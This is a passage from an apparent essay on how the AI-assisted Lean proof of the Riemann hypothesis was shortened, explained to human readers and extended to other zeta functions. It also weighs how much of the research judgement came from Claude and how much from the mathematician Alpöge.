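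Claude took part in both the original and the rewrite, so the original's wastefulness probably reflects the aim of the first project more than a limit of the model. Lean accepts a valid proof of any length, and Alpöge wanted a proof as soon as possible. He predicted that others would simplify it, "likely immediately", and they did in five days. But the rewrite started from a finished proof, and Sernau's team hasn't explained how much of the new structure came from people. Writing this economically during a search would leave an agent with much less to keep track of, but nobody has yet shown an agent doing so.

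A shorter proof is not always easier to understand. Sernau's readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one and includes documentation and a guide for readers.

Further shortening has been slow. By the morning of November 27, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the readable edition still had about 480,000 lines, and the final theorem depended on only 1.5% fewer definitions and lemmas. Dehaye compares this to a search stuck in a local minimum, where small changes don't help and progress needs a bigger idea. Two days is a short time to judge by, and Dehaye was working on a competing way to shorten the proof, but the pattern resembles AlphaEvolve's plateaus.

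### What remained to be explained

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, almost immediately began writing a guide for human readers with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, from November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves using results from the literature.

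It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. A reader could learn within two days why the inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the inequality is true. Lean had already verified the inequality, so only the explanation was missing.

That gap contained nearly all of the new mathematics. Liu's written proof is about 700 pages long. The step from the bound on primes to the zeros takes seven pages, while the comparison that gives the lower bound for the determinant takes about 230. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still left the central arithmetic bound unproved.

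Liu's paper relies only on published results, not the Lean files, and follows Sernau's arrangement of the argument. Codex and Claude helped with drafting, reasoning and checking. The paper is 700 pages long, which suggests how much the 250,000 pages could be shortened but also means that few people can have checked it closely. Hundreds of mathematicians had meanwhile crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

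On November 29, Liu and the AI company Axiom Math independently released extensions of the method to the zeta functions of many other number systems. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes the core of the argument in one sentence, as a determinant of repeated theta lifts bounded above and below. So within nine days, people and AI systems knew the proof well enough to adapt it, which is real progress towards understanding even if the people relied on AI to do the adapting.

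Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have waited to release the proof. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a blog post by a number theorist (Persiflage, 2026), takes the opposite view. It argues that Alpöge had in effect found a book containing a proof, that everyone could now try to read it, and that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

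### Research judgement with an expert in charge

The Grothendieck project had suggested that AI systems are strong at execution and weak at research judgement. Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis is the best reason so far to doubt that this still holds, because the project was long, cumulative and successful. But Alpöge made most of the large decisions that he describes. He chose the problem, saw the value of a redundant argument among 722 manuscripts, and found the setting to imitate. He also contributed mathematical ideas, so Claude had more help with judgement than the earlier system did.

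Claude's choice of a chain of √X lifts is a counterexample to the simplest version of the earlier finding. Claude was not just carrying out a step that someone else had chosen, and its choice determined what the rest of the project had to build. The choice still resembles session 56 of the Grothendieck project, in which the system found the decisive idea after people had framed the problem. The later weeks may be better evidence, because Alpöge was by then outside his own field and Claude probably chose many of the tools and intermediate goals without an expert who could assess them. If so, it exercised judgement at a level between single lemmas and the whole project. Alpöge's description fits this, but only the unpublished conversations could confirm it.

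The decision to start may have been the hardest one to leave to a model. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters did little better: a week before the announcement, they expected a proof around 2035. A system that chose its projects by such estimates would not have tried this one. Similarly, the coordinator in August saw nothing worth resuming until Sumner insisted.

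Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from his skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computation. Anthropic could find out by testing the same model, provided it had no knowledge of the November proof. The model would be given OpenAI's October manuscripts, the Riemann hypothesis as a goal, and an operator who, like Sumner, only tells it to keep going. If it ignored the redundant argument, or tried the determinant once and dropped it, Alpöge's judgement was essential. If it reached the chain of lifts by itself, the conclusion from the Grothendieck project would no longer apply to it.
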